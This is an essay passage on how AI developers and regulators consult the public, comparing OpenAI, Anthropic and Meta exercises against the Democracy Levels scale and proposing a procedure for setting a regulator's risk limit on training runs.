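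Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went through internal review. OpenAI adopted some of them but, according to LLMBase, a site that summarises AI news, rejected one on tailored political content and postponed one on erotica. OpenAI said the review considered dangers that people could not see when judging single answers, such as large-scale political manipulation. This is a fair reason not to follow a survey automatically. But OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, who might have changed their minds after hearing about those dangers or might have suggested ways to address them.

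OpenAI published the participants' rankings, so outsiders can look for disagreements it missed and compare them with later versions of the Spec, but they cannot observe the internal review. OpenAI explained its refusals voluntarily and could stop at any time, whereas the fifth point would require it to explain them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that public feedback has led to many changes since 2024, but that staff from across the company approve the final text.

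### The Democracy Levels framework

*Democratic AI is Possible* offers a scale for comparing such programmes. The scale measures how much power over a decision has moved from an authority that could act alone to a democratic process, such as a vote or a citizens' assembly. The right-hand column of the table applies each level to a regulator's risk limit for training runs.

| Level | What the democratic process does | Example |
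|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the authority decides alone | The regulator sets the limit |
| L1 | Informs the authority, which chooses when to ask and what to do with the answer | A panel suggests a limit, and the regulator considers it |
| L2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance | The panel's limit applies unless the regulator vetoes it on published grounds |
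| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The regulator must apply the panel's limit if it is feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically under set conditions and makes a binding decision | A new panel meets whenever a model passes a certain capability test |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | Public institutions decide what triggers a panel and how it works |

The paper describes Anthropic's 2023 exercise as arguably a move from L0 to L1. The public's principles informed Anthropic's work, but the company had not set criteria beforehand for accepting, changing or rejecting them. Setting such criteria could have raised the exercise to L2, and a binding promise to adopt the result could have raised it to L3. The paper places Meta's Community Forums at L1 because they only inform the company's policies and products. Two of the paper's 14 authors worked at Meta's AI laboratory, but L1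 is a low rating. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's 2025 exercise belongs at L1.

A higher level is not always better. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 when it rules on individual posts, although nobody designed it to represent the public. The paper therefore also covers whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the authority can bind itself to the result, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it. If a small, badly briefed panel chose the risk limit, making its choice binding would only make any mistake harder to correct.

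The scale also does not measure how important a decision is. A company could reach L3 by letting users make binding decisions about its chatbot's tone of voice while keeping complete control over whether to train a dangerous model. *Democratic AI is Possible* itself says the case for sharing power is stronger when a decision has large effects on outsiders who cannot avoid them. Its examples include setting the safety thresholds a model must meet before release.

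### Narrow agendas and the search for approval

In their public input exercises, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI asked people how chatbots and agents should behave. None of the companies asked them to set such a threshold. OpenAI covers dangerous capabilities in its Preparedness Framework, but its 2025 consultation was about a separate document, the Model Spec. Even in that consultation, the company said it would be less likely to adopt changes to the rules with the most authority, which users and outside developers cannot override.

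A question's wording can also exclude an answer. In October 2024, Meta asked participants how AI agents should “provide proactive, personalized experiences”, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Someone who thought agents should not act without instructions would have had to challenge the question first. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with AI practitioners suggesting that companies usually want quick comments on narrow matters and seldom involve the public in deciding what problem to solve.

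Narrow questions matter more because participants usually cannot add their own and their answers usually do not bind the company. Critics therefore suspect that companies consult people mainly to win approval. Cohen and Suzor quote the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein, who warned in 1969 that participation lets the powerful claim they have considered all sides while keeping things as they are.

Meta's first forum on AI gives some support to this suspicion. NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that the share of the 393 American participants who saw AI's impact as positive rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent, a net change of about 18 people. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* took the results as a sign that advertising campaigns teaching consumers about AI could help the industry.

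People are supposed to change their minds when they deliberate, so a rise in support is not evidence that Meta manipulated anyone. But that rise still gives a company a commercial reason to hold forums, whatever it does with the advice. A better test of its motives would be whether it asks questions that it expects people to answer in ways it won't like, such as whether to delay its next model.

### Errors and interests that advice can reveal

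Public advice can improve a decision even when it is not binding. Anthropic's staff wrote a constitution that discouraged discrimination but did not specifically address people with disabilities. A thousand members of the public noticed the gap, and the company filled it. Disability specialists could have pointed out the same gap, but Anthropic would have had to know to ask them.

OpenAI found that some participants disagreed with its model's rankings because the Spec's wording was ambiguous, which the company could clarify without changing a principle. After reading participants' views, a researcher also concluded that they would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent in one conversation, which the automated analysis had missed. For these purposes the company needs informative comments, and it matters little whether the commenters have any authority.

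Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) likewise claims only that the forums complement advice from experts and others. On these terms, the programmes can improve a developer's rules, which adds to their output legitimacy. They add little input legitimacy, because participants cannot make the company do anything. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that developers play an “outsized role” in selecting a model's values. It learned more about other people's values by asking the public, but this did not reduce that role.

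A regulator could use public input in the same way. Before setting a limit on training runs, it might learn from hospitals that a sudden halt would interrupt patients' treatment, or from banks that its definition of a disaster left out the collapse of a payment system. But advice helps only when the regulator is willing to listen, so people whose interests it prefers to neglect need a way to make it respond.

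### The power to challenge a decision

Cohen and Suzor argue that orderly consultation needs contestation alongside it, because people disagree about what the public interest requires and change their views as they see what a technology does. A consultation that seeks agreement can hide this disagreement, especially if the body running it chose the participants and the agenda. People who were left out need a way to reopen the matter, and a body that expects a challenge has more reason to take them seriously from the start.

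They set three conditions for such a power:

- People must be able to organise. Most existing appeals let one person complain about one decision, such as the removal of a post. Groups need routes of their own, with objective rules for who qualifies instead of invitations from the company.
- Several bodies must be able to check one another. They also need protection from the people they check. Twitter, for example, dissolved its Trust and Safety Council in 2022 after a change of owner.
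- Challengers need information that does not come only from the body they are challenging. It could come from independent audits, a public system for reporting incidents, or a legal right to request documents.

Australia's "robodebt" scheme shows how these conditions work together. It used an automated calculation to demand repayment of welfare benefits, including from many people who did not owe the money. Cohen and Suzor describe how complaints, a whistleblower, press coverage, a class action, an ombudsman and Senate inquiries exposed the scheme's errors and illegality before a Royal Commission examined it. A consultation on how to word the repayment letters would probably not have exposed these problems.

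Frontier AI developers would have the same powers, and they have more lawyers than any patients' group. If every objection suspended a halt order, a developer could finish its training run before the hearing. Courts can also enforce only limits that already exist in law, as Cohen and Suzor note, so a right to challenge is of little use until somebody has set a risk limit. Their argument is most convincing for rules that a body has time to reconsider. An emergency order would have to stay in force while it was being challenged.

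### Public bodies with a duty to answer

The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 combines public consultation with a power to challenge. A federal agency making a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, let anyone comment in writing, and explain the basis and purpose of the final rule. Courts require the agency to answer significant comments. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a judge can send it back if the agency ignored an important objection.

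In 2024, the Supreme Court blocked the Environmental Protection Agency from enforcing a plan to reduce air pollution in 23 states while a lawsuit continued. Commenters had asked whether the plan's requirements would still make sense if some states dropped out, and five of the nine justices thought the agency had probably failed to answer adequately. Meta and OpenAI face no comparable risk if they disregard the people who take part in their public consultations.

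The agency still writes the proposal and makes the decision, although people can petition it to start a new rule. It must also answer arguments, no matter how many people make them. This proved useful in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on internet regulation. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign that broadband companies had paid for.

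Even when an agency answers the arguments it receives, some commenters have more influence than others. The political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that comments from business influenced the final rules while other comments did not. Companies can afford to write detailed technical objections that an agency cannot safely ignore. Developers might have even more influence over a rule on training runs, since they hold most of the evidence.

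The duty also covers only general rules, so it would apply to a risk limit but not to an order against a single developer. It did not apply to the White House accord because a voluntary agreement is not a rule.

The European Union held a large consultation on frontier AI but did not give participants the same right to an answer. Its AI Act called for a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models meet their duties. The AI Office received almost 430 submissions in 2024, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting that September. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and published three drafts for comment, followed by a final text in July 2025.

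Participants could see how the text changed and object to it. The third draft no longer required companies to assess several risks to fundamental rights, including large-scale discrimination, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested publicly. But the Act gave no one the right to a reasoned reply to their comments. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that developers had special workshops with the drafters, while other participants had much less opportunity to speak.

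The final code also left the main decision about risk to the companies. Each developer that signs sets its own limit on the risk it will accept from its most powerful models, and must state that limit in advance and justify it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. So the consultation gave more than a thousand people some influence over how companies explain their risk limits, but they were not asked to choose a common limit.

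### A procedure for setting a risk limit

A regulator could combine the best features of these procedures. Suppose parliament requires the regulator by law to set the risk level above which it may halt a training run. The numbers below are only examples.

1. The law itself states the question: what chance of which kinds of disaster is too high? Any group with 10,000 signatures can add a related question, unless the regulator explains within 30 days why it falls outside the law.
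2. The regulator publishes a draft limit and the evidence for it, including developers' test results, with only dangerous details removed. The draft would allow a halt when the estimated chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people is above 1 in 100,000.
3. Anyone in any country can comment for 90 days, in their own language. A panel of 150 citizens chosen by lot also hears from developers, critics and people who would lose from a halt. Public money pays for groups without their own experts to prepare evidence.
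4. An independent office sorts the comments by argument and publishes both the originals and its summary. Commenters have two weeks to report mistakes. If 38,000 of 50,000 comments are copies of a letter that a developer sent to its users, the office records the number and treats them as one argument.
5. The regulator revises the draft and sends it to parliament, which must approve the limit before it takes effect.
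6. With the revised draft, the regulator publishes a reply to every significant argument. It says what it changed, or why it refused. It owes the citizens' panel a separate reply to each recommendation, and its head must answer the panel's questions in public.
7. Affected people and groups can ask a tribunal to review the approved limit within 60 days. The tribunal can see the confidential evidence and must rule within three months. It can send the limit back to the regulator but cannot write its own. The limit stays in force in the meantime.

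Suppose an association of banks in Ghana comments that the draft counts only deaths, although a model that disabled payment systems could ruin millions of people without killing many. The independent office lists this as a separate argument, even if only one organisation made it. The regulator might add economic collapse to its definition of disaster, or it might refuse because nobody can yet estimate that risk reliably, and promise to look again in a year. Either reply would give members of parliament something to question before they vote. If the regulator didn't reply, the association could go to the tribunal, which would order the regulator to respond.

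A developer might argue in the same consultation that the limit is so strict it would stop nearly all research. The regulator would have to answer this objection as carefully as any other, but could discuss the draft privately with the developer only if it published a record of the meeting. Once the limit was in force, the regulator would not need to consult the public again before halting a run that exceeded it. The developer could appeal against the order, but the run would remain stopped during the appeal.

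The citizens' panel in this procedure would still be close to L1 on the Democracy Levels scale, because the regulator could reject the panel's advice. Unlike in the companies' programmes, parliament would set the question and approve the result, another office would sort the answers, and a tribunal could enforce the duty to reply. The Ghanaian banks would get a reasoned answer and a place to challenge it, but they still could not vote for the parliament that approved the limit.
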